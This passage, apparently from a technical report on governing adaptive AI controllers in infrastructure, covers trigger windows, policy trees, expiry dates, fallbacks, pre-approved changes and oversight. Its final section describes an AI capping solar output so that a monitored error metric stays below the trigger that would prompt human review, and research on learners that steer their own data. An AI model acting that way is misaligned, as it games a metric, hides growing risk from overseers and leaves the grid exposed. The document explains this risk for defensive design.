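The invented grid has the same trade-off. Suppose the operator recalculates the reserve as 2.53 times the standard deviation of recent errors, using one error a day, and that the true standard deviation has just reached 300 megawatts. The table shows the expected rate of shortage immediately after the new reserve takes effect, compared with a target of 50 hours a year.

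| Window | Short hours per year, errors steady | Short hours per year, errors growing by 40 MW a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 71 | 73 |
| 90 days | 57 | 63 |
| One year | 52 | 81 |
| Three years | 50 | 180 |

When errors are steady, a longer window is always better because it gives a less noisy estimate. Noise increases shortages overall, because an estimate that is too low adds more hours of shortage than one that is too high by the same amount saves. When errors are growing, the three-year window is badly out of date and the 90-day window does best. Even the 90-day window misses the target, so the operator would have to add a margin whichever window they chose.

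Windows can also misrepresent rare events. A flood with a 1% chance each year has a 90% chance of being absent from a ten-year window and a 61% chance of being absent from a 50-year one. The optimiser may not keep space for a flood that is absent from its window, and it will treat one that appears in a ten-year window as a once-a-decade event. Designers can avoid this by updating averages from the recent window and using a much longer record, or simulated extremes, to represent rare events at their proper frequency.

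Revision at fixed intervals doesn't need a well-chosen signpost, and it can make results more predictable. Huang and colleagues found that results varied less between futures when the rules for an Australian reservoir changed every decade than when they stayed fixed. That would help planners judge when the reservoir needs something more expensive than a new rule. Sunkara and colleagues object that a fixed schedule ignores what is happening to the system, so a revision may come too late or for no reason. Frequent revision avoids late changes but creates a lot of work. A rule revised every year until 2100 would need more than 70 rounds of testing and approval.

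### Policy trees

Both methods described so far leave the designer to choose the indicators in advance. *Policy trees* are a way of searching for indicators, thresholds and actions together. A policy tree is a series of yes-or-no tests. Each test compares one indicator with a threshold, and the answer leads to another test or to an action. An outer rule for the invented grid might read:

- If a year's forecast errors have a standard deviation above 343 megawatts, re-optimise the reserve.
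- If not, but more than 2,000 megawatts of new solar has connected, re-optimise the reserve.
- Otherwise, keep the present rule.

An engineer wrote the tests in this example, but a computer can find them through policy tree optimisation. One method, genetic programming, starts with a population of random trees and simulates each of them in many futures. It keeps the trees with the best results, swaps branches between them, changes some of the thresholds and repeats the process. Trying every possible tree is impractical. With 20 indicators and 50 possible thresholds for each, there are 1,000 possible tests, and a billion ways to fill a tree that has three.

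In *Policy tree optimization for threshold-based water resources management over multiple timescales*, Herman and Giuliani (2018) applied the method to Folsom Reservoir, also in California. Their trees set the conditions for releasing water before floods and conserving it before droughts. Some indicators described long-term shifts in climate, so a single tree could both run the reservoir and adapt to them. Giuliani's earlier *Policy tree optimization for adaptive management of water resources systems* (2017) reports that the trees outperformed rules designed by dynamic programming, the method of working backwards used in the Mombasa dam study.

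People can read the finished tree. Politecnico di Milano's *California reservoirs* points out that operators can compare it with the historical rules to see what would have to change. They could also reject a tree that makes no physical sense, such as one that releases less water when a flood is coming. A neural network might perform better in some cases, but a reviewer can't check it line by line. A useful compromise for an AI system would be a short tree as the outer rule, with a complex inner rule under it if the task needs one.

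Cohen and Herman (2021), in *Dynamic Adaptation of Water Resources Systems Under Uncertainty*, extended the search to a whole region. Their policies could build infrastructure, change how reservoirs operate or manage water use differently as conditions in northern California changed. They then tested the policies in futures the search had not used, and compared those that still worked with those that failed. The two groups took much the same actions but differed in their indicators, especially in how the indicators averaged past data.

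That result supports spending more effort on signposts than on listing possible responses, at least where the responses are well known. A policy that builds the right reservoir in response to a meaningless fluctuation will do well only if the fluctuation happens to come at the right time.

### Rules that fit one history too closely

A search that tries thousands of rules will find some that do well by luck. Suppose 100 candidate rules are equally good, and chance events in the simulation shift each one's measured shortages by about 10 hours a year in either direction. If the chance effects are independent, the best-looking rule will appear about 25 hours a year better than it is. Fitting a rule to accidents in its training data in this way is called *overfitting*.

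Reservoir rules that overfit often do so to the order in which floods and droughts arrived. A rule might keep the reservoir full after three wet years because a drought happened to follow three wet years in the record. Herman (2019), in *Policy trees for long-term adaptation*, found that policy trees for expanding a reservoir did worse in new futures than in the ones used to train them. He argued that the choice of training futures probably matters more than the search method.

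One remedy is to resample the historical record. Brodeur, Steinschneider and Herman (2020), in *Bootstrap aggregation and cross-validation methods to reduce overfitting in reservoir policy search*, created alternative records of daily flows at Folsom this way, guided by a reconstruction of the river's distant past. They tried two techniques from machine learning. One selects rules by their performance on data that the search did not use. The other trains several rules on different resampled records and combines their decisions. Selecting rules on separate data improved the balance between water supply and flood risk on new records, as did some ways of combining rules, and neither technique needed extra computing. However, a combined rule made of ten trees is much harder to read than a single tree.

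Choosing harder training cases can also help. Cohen and colleagues adjusted 34 parameters in the rules for Oroville and two other reservoirs. For each of their 97 projections, they measured *baseline regret*, the gap between the existing rules' results and the best results possible with advance knowledge of that future. They trained rules on different groups of projections and tested each set of rules on the remaining projections.

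In the held-out futures with high regret, rules trained on 13 high-regret projections did about as well as rules trained on all 50 available for training. In wet futures with low regret, those 13 projections produced better rules than 37 low-regret projections that covered both wet and dry conditions. For an AI developer, this suggests collecting situations where the present system has the most room for improvement, instead of adding more ordinary days. The best rules mostly worked by holding back some water in case the rest of the year was dry. The rules' scores are probably too favourable, because Cohen and colleagues first discarded any rule that failed to beat the existing ones in every held-out future, which an operator choosing a rule in advance cannot do.

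Data that are too clean can also cause overfitting. *Influence of Subseasonal-to-Annual Water Supply Forecasts on Many-Objective Water System Robustness* (2024) compares rules for controlling the outflow of Lake Ontario. Rules trained with perfect forecasts were less robust across a wide range of futures than rules trained with noisier long-range forecasts, presumably because the first group relied on information that real operators never get. The study also found that simple indicators that could serve as triggers are hard to identify where several objectives interact in complicated ways.

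Herman and colleagues distinguish two ways to test an adaptive rule. Testers can generate more futures from the same assumptions, which shows whether the rule has overfitted to a particular sequence of events. They can also change the assumptions, such as the distributions that quantities are drawn from. For the invented grid, the first test would use new random errors from a normal distribution. The second might use a distribution with more extreme errors, or assume that a tenth of the reserve fails to start. An operator needs both tests because a rule can pass the first and fail the second.

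### Why there is no single best outer rule

Engineers might hope to settle these choices by computing the best possible outer rule. In principle the calculation is simple:

best rule = the rule with the lowest average, over all futures, of total cost from now to the end of the planning period

Herman and colleagues explain that averaging a rule's results over possible futures requires a probability for each future, and for a problem as deeply uncertain as climate adaptation, there are no such probabilities to use. Averaging the results across 97 climate projections doesn't avoid the problem, because it treats the projections as equally likely. Climate models also share components, so agreement among ten of them may be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent models.

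The calculation also needs a model of how people will respond. A larger reservoir can encourage cities to use more water, which leaves them more exposed in the next drought. The studies that Herman and colleagues reviewed often varied the amount of demand, but none varied the structure of the model that links people and water. There is also no agreement on how many futures are enough. One of the reviewed studies optimised its rules on ten simulated rainfall sequences, and another used 100,000 futures. People also disagree about trade-offs, such as how much flood damage to accept for a more reliable water supply.

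The better window in the table above depends on how likely it is that errors on the grid are growing, and that probability is unknown. The one-year window gives fewer shortages than the 90-day window if errors are steady, but more if they are growing by 40 megawatts a year. On average, the one-year window gives fewer shortages if the chance of growth is below about 22%, and the 90-day window gives fewer if it is higher. Two competent engineers who put the chance at 10% and 40% will therefore calculate different best rules, and more computing won't settle their disagreement.

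Herman and colleagues conclude that even the most advanced optimisation can only produce candidates for people to examine further. They are more optimistic about short-term operation, where forecasts and past records describe the uncertainty reasonably well. In a two-level design, engineers may therefore find a nearly optimal inner rule for present conditions, while the outer rule remains a judgement that they can test but not prove correct.

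### When the outer rule goes out of date

The outer rule's thresholds also rest on assumptions. On the invented grid, the trigger of 343 megawatts is based on the assumption that errors grow by 40 megawatts a year and that a revision takes six months. If growth doubles to 80 megawatts a year, a one-year average will run 40 megawatts behind, showing 343 when the true figure is 383. The tipping point of 400 is then less than three months away, so the revised rule will arrive more than three months too late, even though every part of the system has worked as designed.

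A third rule could monitor the growth rate and lower the trigger when growth speeds up, but it would need its own threshold for deciding that growth had changed, and that threshold could also go out of date. A fourth rule could monitor the third, but it would have the same problem, as would every rule added after it.

Each new level also takes longer to estimate than the one below it. One year of daily errors gives the standard deviation with a standard error of about 11 megawatts. Estimating its growth means comparing two such years, which raises the standard error to about 16 megawatts a year. Estimating whether that growth is speeding up means comparing three years, with a standard error of about 27. At 80 megawatts a year, the standard deviation would grow from 300 to 460 megawatts in the two years that the third rule needs, passing the tipping point on the way.

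Engineers would also have very little experience on which to test the higher levels. The inner rule makes 8,760 hourly decisions a year. The outer rule might order a revision every two years, and a third rule might change the outer one once a decade. Engineers would probably replace the whole system before they had seen the third rule act five times.

Extra levels can still be useful if a particular kind of change is likely and easy to measure. But they can't end the regress, because each level responds only to quantities its designers chose, using a procedure they fixed in advance. In practice, the regress ends with an expiry date followed by a review in which people can change anything, including the outer rule.

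An *expiry date* is a date on which a rule loses its authority unless somebody renews it. It needs no signpost, so it works even if every sensor looks normal and the designers were watching the wrong things. It is also stronger than a reminder to hold a review, which busy people can postpone. The date should allow enough time to finish a revision even if conditions change as fast as anyone thinks plausible:

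time to expiry = (tipping point − present value) ÷ fastest plausible growth − lead time

With a tipping point of 400 megawatts, a present value of 300, growth of up to 80 a year and a lead time of six months, this gives

(400 − 300) ÷ 80 − 0.5 = 0.75 years

The review would have to start within nine months. If the operator were confident that growth would not exceed 40 megawatts a year, starting it within two years would be enough.

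The fastest plausible growth is also an assumption, and a sudden change could still make the rule fail before it expires. But an error in that assumption lasts only until the expiry date, whereas a trigger set at the wrong value might never fire. Automatic revisions must not restart the countdown to expiry. Otherwise, an AI that revised its inner rule every six months would never reach a nine-month expiry date, and nobody would ever have to review the outer rule.

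When the date arrives, reviewers should go through the outer rule like any other, using a worksheet of its assumptions. For the grid, that means checking the growth rate, the lead time, the length of the window and the link between solar capacity and forecast errors. They should also ask questions they cannot answer by re-optimising, such as whether 50 hours of shortage is still an acceptable target and whether a single reserve figure is still the right kind of rule.

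Human reviewers can miss things too. The managers who set American duck-hunting quotas revised them every year using models that all left out climate change. Reviewers are more likely to notice such a gap if at least one of them had no part in designing the rule, and if they start with what has surprised operators since the last review. Human review is valuable because it can take in evidence nobody planned to collect, as the Dutch Signal Group did with the Antarctic research behind its 2017 warning.

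## Deciding who approves a revision and what runs meanwhile

When a trigger fires, the old rule is still running the equipment and its replacement may be months away. The operator has to decide what to do that day and who may approve the new rule later, and both decisions are easier to make in advance.

### Four responses to a trigger

An operator can respond to a trigger in four ways, and can combine them:

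- *Alert people.* The AI keeps running while engineers investigate.
- *Reduce the AI's authority.* The AI has to work within narrower limits or get approval for each action.
- *Switch to the fallback.* Operators withdraw the AI altogether.
- *Install a change approved in advance.* The operator makes a revision whose range and tests the approving body accepted before the trigger fired.

| Response | Time to take effect | How easily operators can undo it | When it suits |
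|---|---|---|---|
| Alert people | Minutes to days | There is nothing to undo | The rule still has a margin and the cause is unclear |
| Reduce authority | Seconds to minutes, if the limits are ready | Easily | The AI is still useful but its errors are growing |
| Switch to fallback | Seconds if automatic, longer by hand | Easily, if the equipment can change over smoothly | The AI's outputs are unsafe, or nobody can tell |
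| Install approved change | Hours to months, depending on the tests | Varies with the change | Engineers understand the cause |

The response has to come before the harm is done. In Spain, the whole system collapsed 27 seconds after the first transformer tripped, so alerting a control room would not have helped. On the invented grid, forecast errors grow over months, so engineers have time to investigate.

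Whether a mistake can be undone also matters. A grid operator can stop buying extra reserve tomorrow, but a waterworks can't recall badly treated water once people have drunk it, so it makes sense for the waterworks to switch to the fallback first and investigate afterwards.

The same reasoning can apply to approvals. A shift operator acting alone should be able to take a quick, reversible step towards caution, but restoring the AI's authority should require a second person's approval. This works only if engineers have agreed beforehand which steps are cautious. Disconnecting customers during the Iberian blackout was supposed to protect the grid, but it raised the voltage further.

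### What the joint guidance recommends

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners hold humans responsible for safety, however much of the work an AI does. They advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

If an AI only makes recommendations, operators can put them through their existing procedure for approving changes. The guidance calls for more caution with AI that acts directly on equipment, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. If an AI rewrites control logic, operators should require a person to step in at certain points, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold or conflicts with another sensor's.

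Operators should also define safe operating bounds and set thresholds, such as a minimum level of performance, for returning to non-AI systems. Their emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Supply contracts should let the operator, not the vendor, decide when to disable AI features.

The guidance is voluntary and gives no numbers for these thresholds, which is reasonable for a document that covers everything from dams to traffic lights. It recommends that organisations assign roles clearly but lets them decide who approves a new version of a model. An operator could follow all of it and still have no plan for when a trigger fires.

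### Safety limits and a simpler backup

The simplest way to contain a learned controller is to limit its output. If the controller proposes 850 megawatts of reserve and the safety minimum is 1,012, the grid holds 1,012. The limit works regardless of how the controller chose its figure, so engineers don't have to understand its reasoning.

Some dangers build up over time, and a limit on each separate action won't catch them. A monitor can then watch the state of the plant and hand control to a simpler backup before the danger becomes unavoidable. Control engineers call this a *Simplex architecture*. The handover has to happen early enough for the backup to succeed:

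handover point = limit − fastest possible rise × time the backup needs

Suppose a water tank overflows at 5 metres, the AI can fill it by at most 2 centimetres a minute, and the backup takes 15 minutes to stop the flow. The monitor must take over at

5 − 0.02 × 15 = 4.7 metres

If the AI could also open a second inlet and double the flow, the handover point would fall to 4.4 metres. Engineers should base the handover point on the fastest rise the AI could cause, even if it has never behaved that way, because the backup is meant to handle unexpected behaviour.

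Engineers can concentrate their safety case on the monitor, the limits and the backup, as with the supervisor that Myklebust and colleagues propose. However, a cautious handover point sometimes takes control from an AI that was working correctly. Control could also pass back and forth if the water level hovers around 4.7 metres, so the backup should keep control until a person restores the AI.

### When the fallback is out of date too

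The fallback may depend on the same assumptions as the AI, even though operators often consider it safe because it is older and simpler. Suppose the standard deviation of forecast errors on the invented grid has reached 400 megawatts, and the operator withdraws the AI and returns to the original 900-megawatt rule. The grid would then be short of power at a rate of 107 hours a year, compared with about 50 under the 1,012-megawatt rule the operator had just abandoned.

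A fallback can also share sensors with the AI, so if new meters give false readings, a manual schedule that uses them will be wrong too. Engineers should therefore list the fallback's assumptions on its own worksheet and test it in the same simulated futures as the main rule. They should also check that it can cope with the conditions, usually abnormal ones, in which they expect to need it.

The fallback depends partly on people, who lose skills they don't use. If the AI fails twice a year and six crews share the shifts, each crew will run the system by hand about once every three years. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn about this loss of skill and recommend training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as separate sensors or their own senses. Regular manual shifts would help too, though only a simulator can safely give crews practice in a rare emergency.

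Manual operation also requires enough staff. Operators at K-water needed more than half an hour to adjust a chemical dose. A fault in software shared by dozens of plants could send them all back to manual operation on the same day, and each might have only enough staff to supervise the AI. An annual drill at one plant would not reveal that problem.

### Changes approved in advance

Approving a range of changes in advance can shorten the lead time without giving up the review. The EU's AI Act allows for this. It treats AI as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's recitals say such components directly protect infrastructure, people or property, but the infrastructure does not need them in order to function. The invented reserve AI is therefore a borderline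 case, since it helps prevent blackouts but is also part of running the grid.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, and a substantial modification requires a new one. The Act exempts changes to a system that keeps learning in service if the provider determined them in advance, had them assessed at the start and described them in the technical documentation. A provider could, for example, document that a model will recalculate certain parameters within stated bounds. Adding a new kind of input later would fall outside the exemption and might require a new assessment.

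For most infrastructure systems, the provider does this assessment itself, so "approved in advance" may mean only that the provider wrote the change down and judged it acceptable. An operator who wants independent approval will have to arrange it.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this group of systems, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Operators should confirm the date in force before planning a project around it.

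American medical regulation offers a more detailed template. Since a change in the law in December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each. The FDA's guidance for AI devices divides the plan into three parts:

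- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and installing each new version;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another.

The changes have to keep the device within its intended use, and a change that fails the protocol's tests does not qualify. The plan suits infrastructure because people must agree on the tests before they know the results. Otherwise, engineers under pressure to fix a failing rule might persuade themselves that a weak result is good enough.

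The template only partly applies to power grids. A manufacturer can test a scan-reading AI on thousands of past cases with known diagnoses. A grid operator has one grid and very few blackouts to learn from, so its tests have to rely much more on simulation. The operator also needs a regulator or board willing to take on the FDA's role.

### A one-page plan for the reserve

The plan below adapts the FDA's template to the invented grid, which now holds 1,012 megawatts of reserve. All figures in the plan are invented or follow from earlier calculations.

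| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Purpose | No more than 50 hours of shortage a year |
| Triggers | A year's forecast errors have a standard deviation of 343 MW, or 2,000 MW of new solar has connected |
| Same-day response | The shift manager raises the reserve to 1,170 MW for up to six months |
| Changes approved in advance | A recalculated minimum reserve between 1,012 and 1,300 MW |
| Changes that need full approval | Any figure outside that range, new inputs, a new type of model or a new shortage target |
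| Test | At most 50 short hours a year in simulation, with the errors expected two years after installation and 10% of the reserve failing to start |
| Approval | Two engineers, one of whom did not work on the new version |
| Main risks | Errors grow faster than 80 MW a year; customers pay for reserve they don't need |
| If the new version fails | Operators restore the old version but keep at least 1,170 MW |
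| Fallback | Staff hold 1,300 MW by hand, using a schedule that doesn't depend on the AI |
| Expiry | Nine months after approval; if nobody renews the plan, the grid holds 1,300 MW until somebody does |

If errors grow by 80 megawatts a year instead of 40, the trigger alone is not enough, because the 1,012-megawatt rule fails more than three months before the revision arrives. Raising the reserve to 1,170 megawatts the same day moves the tipping point to about 462 megawatts, which errors would reach almost a year after the trigger fires. The additional reserve costs about $19,000 a day, or $3.5 million over six months, and the operator can cancel it if the alarm is false.

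The test also affects the final figure. Earlier, 1,170 megawatts was enough to last two years after installation, on the assumption that all of it worked. If 10% fails to start, the grid needs

1,170 ÷ 0.9 = 1,300 megawatts

That is the top of the approved range. If engineers find anything worse, such as faster growth, they have to get full approval. This is inconvenient, but a range wide enough to cover every possible finding would do little to limit them.

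### Sharing a decision between an AI and a reference rule

Operators can also reduce an AI's authority by degrees. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes blending the AI's recommendation with one from an independently validated reference process:

action = *w* × AI recommendation + (1 − *w*) × reference recommendation

The weight *w* runs from 0, where the AI's recommendation has no effect, to 1, where it alone sets the reserve. If the AI recommends 1,300 megawatts of reserve, the reference rule recommends 1,012, and *w* is 0.25, then the grid holds 1,084.

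An outer procedure chooses the weight. It estimates which hidden state the world is probably in, such as a calm or a turbulent market, and updates that estimate with Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. It then picks the weight with the best expected long-term result, after subtracting penalties for risk, for departing from the reference and for the cost of intervening. One penalty grows with the AI's weight and with a quantity that Dixon calls *Belief-at-Risk*:

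Belief-at-Risk = uncertainty × (1 + recent change in beliefs) × expected loss

Uncertainty here is 0 when the organisation is sure of the state and 1 when every state seems equally likely, so Belief-at-Risk can fall as the organisation becomes surer that something is wrong. Suppose the state is either "normal", with no loss, or "faulty", with a loss of 100, and beliefs have not changed recently. If both states seem equally likely, Belief-at-Risk is 1 × 1 × 50 = 50. If the organisation becomes 99% sure that the state is faulty, and its beliefs then settle, uncertainty falls to about 0.08 and Belief-at-Risk to 8. The separate penalty for operational risk may offset this, but an operator should not use Belief-at-Risk alone as an alarm.

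Dixon tested the method on simulated investments, with 500 runs for each quality of AI. The table shows average annual growth.

| Simulated AI | Reference alone | AI alone | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

With the fragile AI, the blend cut the average worst fall in value from 35% to 12.5%, but with the perfect AI, it removed about two-thirds of the possible gain over the reference.

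In a separate comparison with five simpler policies, Dixon's method scored highest for three of the four kinds of AI. For the fourth, a persistently poor AI, a rule that pulls decisions back towards the reference did slightly better. The comparison favours Dixon's method because the score, which rewards useful AI advice and penalises risky delegation, is close to what the method is designed to maximise. On the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return relative to risk, it tied on average rank with a simple rule based on the AI's reported confidence.

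Dixon also replayed historical market data with cached AI outputs. When the quality of the AI's evidence improved, the AI's weight rose from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended, but the Sharpe ratio of the resulting decisions fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon says the tests examine how the policy allocates authority, not whether it makes money. An infrastructure operator would still want results to improve when the AI's weight rises.

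Changing only the AI's reported confidence had no effect on the AI's weight. This is sensible, since a model can be confidently wrong, but it follows from the design because the objective has no term for confidence.

Blending two safe recommendations can also produce an unsafe one. Dixon proves that a blend of two permitted actions is itself permitted if the set of permitted actions is *convex*, meaning that it contains everything between any two of its members. Reserve levels above a minimum satisfy this condition, but the safe settings of many machines don't. Suppose a hydropower turbine runs safely at 60 megawatts and at 140 but vibrates dangerously between 80 and 120. If the reference recommends 60, the AI recommends 140 and the two have equal weight, the turbine will run at 100. For such equipment, the operator should choose one of the recommendations or check the blend against the safety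 limits before acting on it.

### Lake Mendocino: from a 1950s manual to forecasts

Lake Mendocino, a reservoir in northern California, shows how an institution can loosen an old rule in stages. Its new rule uses weather forecasts and leaves the decisions to people, but an AI operator would face the same approval problem.

The US Army Corps of Engineers finished Coyote Valley Dam in 1959 and ran it by flood rules from that decade. Operators had to release water to make room for the next storm even when dry weather was forecast. The Corps updated the manual in 1986 and 2011 without changing the flood schedules, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025). Lake Mendocino became a much less reliable source of water after 2006, when diversions into it from the Eel River fell.

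National policy had to change too. In May 2016 the Corps added a sentence to its regulations letting operators use forecasts to plan future operations, while still telling them to base releases on observed conditions as far as practicable (quoted in Talbot and Yeates, 2026, *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*).

Researchers first tried the idea in simulation. One study found that using forecasts would have raised the lake's median storage by 33% between 1985 and 2010 without increasing flood risk (Taylor, Brodeur and colleagues, 2024, *Variability, Attributes, and Drivers of Optimal Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies*). The Corps then allowed temporary departures from the manual, which it calls deviations. It approved a major one in January 2019 (Coleman, 2019, *The Corps approves major deviation for Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations effort*).

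The trials covered a fairly wet year and then the third driest in 127 years. In the dry year, operators stored over 11,000 acre-feet (19%) more water than the old rules would have allowed. *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations*, a page from the local water agency, Sonoma Water, says the extra water probably kept the lake from running dry in October 2021.

Good results did not lead to immediate approval. Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues noted in *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (2020) that their study did not address every requirement for changing the manual. The Corps invited public comment on a draft environmental assessment in summer 2025, and officials signed the new manual that October.

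Under the new rule for Lake Mendocino, operators may store up to 11,650 acre-feet of water in space that the old manual kept empty for floods. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Coyote Valley Dam-Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025) explains that the Corps bases this storage on five-day forecasts of river flow and keeps full authority over the dam. Sonoma Water runs the forecasting tool at least once a day in winter and spring and recommends releases to the Corps, which makes the decision.

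The new manual came almost 20 years after diversions fell and nearly seven years after the major deviation. The deviations made that delay bearable because the lake gained water while the manual was pending. An AI operator could do the same by letting a new model act within a fixed cap for a limited time and deciding later whether to approve it permanently.

Sonoma Water reports no increase in downstream flooding over seven years of trials. That is encouraging, but seven years is too short to test a rule against rare floods, so the safety case still depends mostly on simulation and the cap.

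Other reservoirs may gain less. When Taylor and colleagues simulated forecast-based rules at 14 reservoirs elsewhere in California, storage rose by an average of 8.1% of capacity, and most of the benefit was concentrated in a few years. The rules also overfitted unless the training data included large floods.

### The Colorado River guidelines expire

The seven Colorado River states never agreed on a replacement for their expiring guidelines. In June 2026, during the river's worst water year on record, the federal government said it would impose a ten-year plan if the deadlock continued (Myskow, 2026, *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River*).

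The federal government finalized its plan for managing the Colorado River on 21 August. Winslow (2026), in *Feds finalize plan for managing the Colorado River with no state deal*, describes the plan as a response to the lack of an agreement among the states. In *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026), the U.S. Department of the Interior announced detailed guidelines for two years within a ten-year framework that allows a broad range of operations. Both main reservoirs had reached record lows in the weeks before the plan was finalized.

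This resembles a change approved in advance, because officials can write new guidelines every few years without reopening the whole framework. But the states had not agreed to the range. Arizona will lose 760,000 acre-feet a year, about 27% of its supply and 48% more than its previous cuts, according to ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026).

The old Colorado River agreements lapsed at midnight on 1 October (Winslow, 2026, *The states' agreements for the Colorado River have expired, what happens next?*). Two weeks later, Arizona joined Nevada's legal challenge to the new rules (Heath, 2026, *'Drawing a line in the sand'*). On 6 November, the federal government was asking for more time to respond (Klepp, 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*).

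The expiry date forced a decision because somebody had the power to impose one, but it could not produce an agreement. A party that expects to do well under the default, or in court, has little reason to compromise before the deadline. Anyone who gives a rule an expiry date should also specify what happens if nobody renews it, and choose a default that is safe but unattractive to the people who can renew it. On the invented grid, the default of 1,300 megawatts costs about $35,000 a day more than the present reserve, which should give a manager a reason to act before the rule expires.

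### Keeping political commitment to a trigger

Even a well-designed trigger can fail if the people in charge have lost interest by the time it fires. In *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management*, Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2017) draw on the Dutch Delta Programme and London's flood plan. Several of them worked on these programmes, so they are well informed but not neutral.

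Researchers found that adaptive plans helped win approval at the start because politicians could commit to the next steps without having to decide what to do in the distant future. In the Netherlands, parliament accepted the strategies and provided €17 billion up to 2028. Setting money aside in advance also makes a trigger more credible, because the response does not have to compete for funds when the trigger is reached.

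Commitment was harder to maintain once ministries and local authorities took over the work. In a survey of people involved in the Delta Programme, 43% worried that it would lose its ability to adapt after the handover. As part of its response, the programme follows a fixed schedule, reviewing its strategies every six years and considering every 12 years whether to revise the flood safety standards.

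Dutch planners had to suspend work on the timing of freshwater measures because the policy goals were not precise enough to define a tipping point. A target such as "adequate reserve" would cause the same problem for an AI operator, which needs a figure that the regulator has accepted, such as 50 hours of shortage a year.

Waiting for a trigger also affects other people's plans. Bloemen and colleagues point out that farmers may hesitate to expand if they don't know whether the government will secure more fresh water. Their hesitation can be useful if it keeps them from depending more on that water, but it can also delay worthwhile investment. On a grid, battery companies may not build until they know the operator will buy more reserve. If the operator published the trigger and the planned response, these companies would at least know what to watch.

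Each small improvement to a system can make a larger change harder to accept, because people don't want to abandon what they have just paid for. An operator who has retrained the same model ten times may be reluctant to admit that the grid needs a different kind of rule. Reviewers could counter this by comparing the cost of each proposed revision with the cost of replacing the system, ignoring money already spent.

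Institutions may act on simple instructions more readily than on sophisticated ones. Bloemen and colleagues cite research on English flood planning, where officials had to allow for a 20% increase in peak river flows. Experts considered the figure makeshift at best, but it changed plans. Guidance on sea-level rise followed the latest science and allowed for regular updates, but it worked less well and made institutions more anxious about whether and how to act.

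## Keeping the trigger independent of the AI and of attackers

The reserve plan for the hypothetical grid relies on a measurement of how widely forecast errors vary over a year. The AI can change that measurement through its own actions, and so can anyone who gains access to the sensor data. In either case, the trigger may not activate even as conditions get worse.

### How an AI can hold down its own signpost

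Suppose the operator lets the AI cap the output of solar farms, which is sometimes necessary when there is too much power. The AI's training penalises shortages and unused reserve but not wasted solar energy. On a partly cloudy day, a group of farms could produce 500 megawatts on average, with a standard deviation of 100. If the AI caps them at 400, they will usually produce exactly 400, and the standard deviation falls to about 26. The forecast becomes much more accurate, but the farms lose an average of 108 megawatts, more than a fifth of what they could have produced.

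Now suppose the AI does this across the whole grid. After three years, the standard deviation of forecast errors would have grown from 300 to 420 megawatts without caps. If all the growth comes from new solar farms, and their errors are unrelated to the rest, the solar part is

√(420² − 300²) ≈ 294 megawatts

Caps set one standard deviation below the forecast reduce that part to about 77 megawatts, so the operator sees a total of

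√(300² + 77²) ≈ 310 megawatts

The trigger's value is 343, so it does not fire. Yet the grid now depends on the caps, because the 1,012-megawatt reserve can cover a standard deviation of at most 400. If the link that sends the caps to the farms failed, the grid would run short of power at a rate of about 70 hours a year, and the next revision would still be six months away.

The problem shows up instead as wasted energy, averaging about 318 megawatts while the caps apply. At eight hours a day, that is about 930,000 megawatt-hours a year, worth $19 million at an invented price of $20 each. About 50 megawatts of extra reserve would have kept shortages within the 50-hour limit without any caps, at a cost of $2.2 million a year. The AI's training rewarded it for reducing shortages, which the caps do. The low reading that hides the problem is a side effect nobody designed.

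Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Their example is a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest error on a fixed set of data. With performative predictions, the data depend on the model, so the relevant measure is

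performative risk = average error of a model on the data that result from using it

Retraining may not reveal the problem. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it has the lowest possible error on the data it produces, so that retraining returns the same model. They prove that repeated retraining leads to such a model if the error measure is well behaved and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. In *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare these stable points to echo chambers, because the data produced there never contradict the model.

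Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also distinguish two ways a model can reduce error: it can *learn* to predict the present data better, or *steer* the world towards data that are easier to predict. On the invented grid, the fall from 420 to 310 megawatts comes entirely from steering. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding models that work well on the data that result from their use. A grid operator can't adopt that aim unchanged, because shutting down every solar farm would make solar output perfectly predictable.

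### When an outer loop finds the trick

A simple learning system may never discover that it can influence its data, but adding a second level of learning can change that. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave a learner two random quantities to predict, both with an average of zero. The intended answer was zero for both, but predicting more than 0.5 for one made the other perfectly predictable at the next step.

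Learners did not pick up this trick in ordinary training. The researchers then added an outer loop that ran several learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many learners adopted the trick, although the error measure had not changed. The outer loop compared results over many steps, so it could favour learners that had made later steps easier for themselves.

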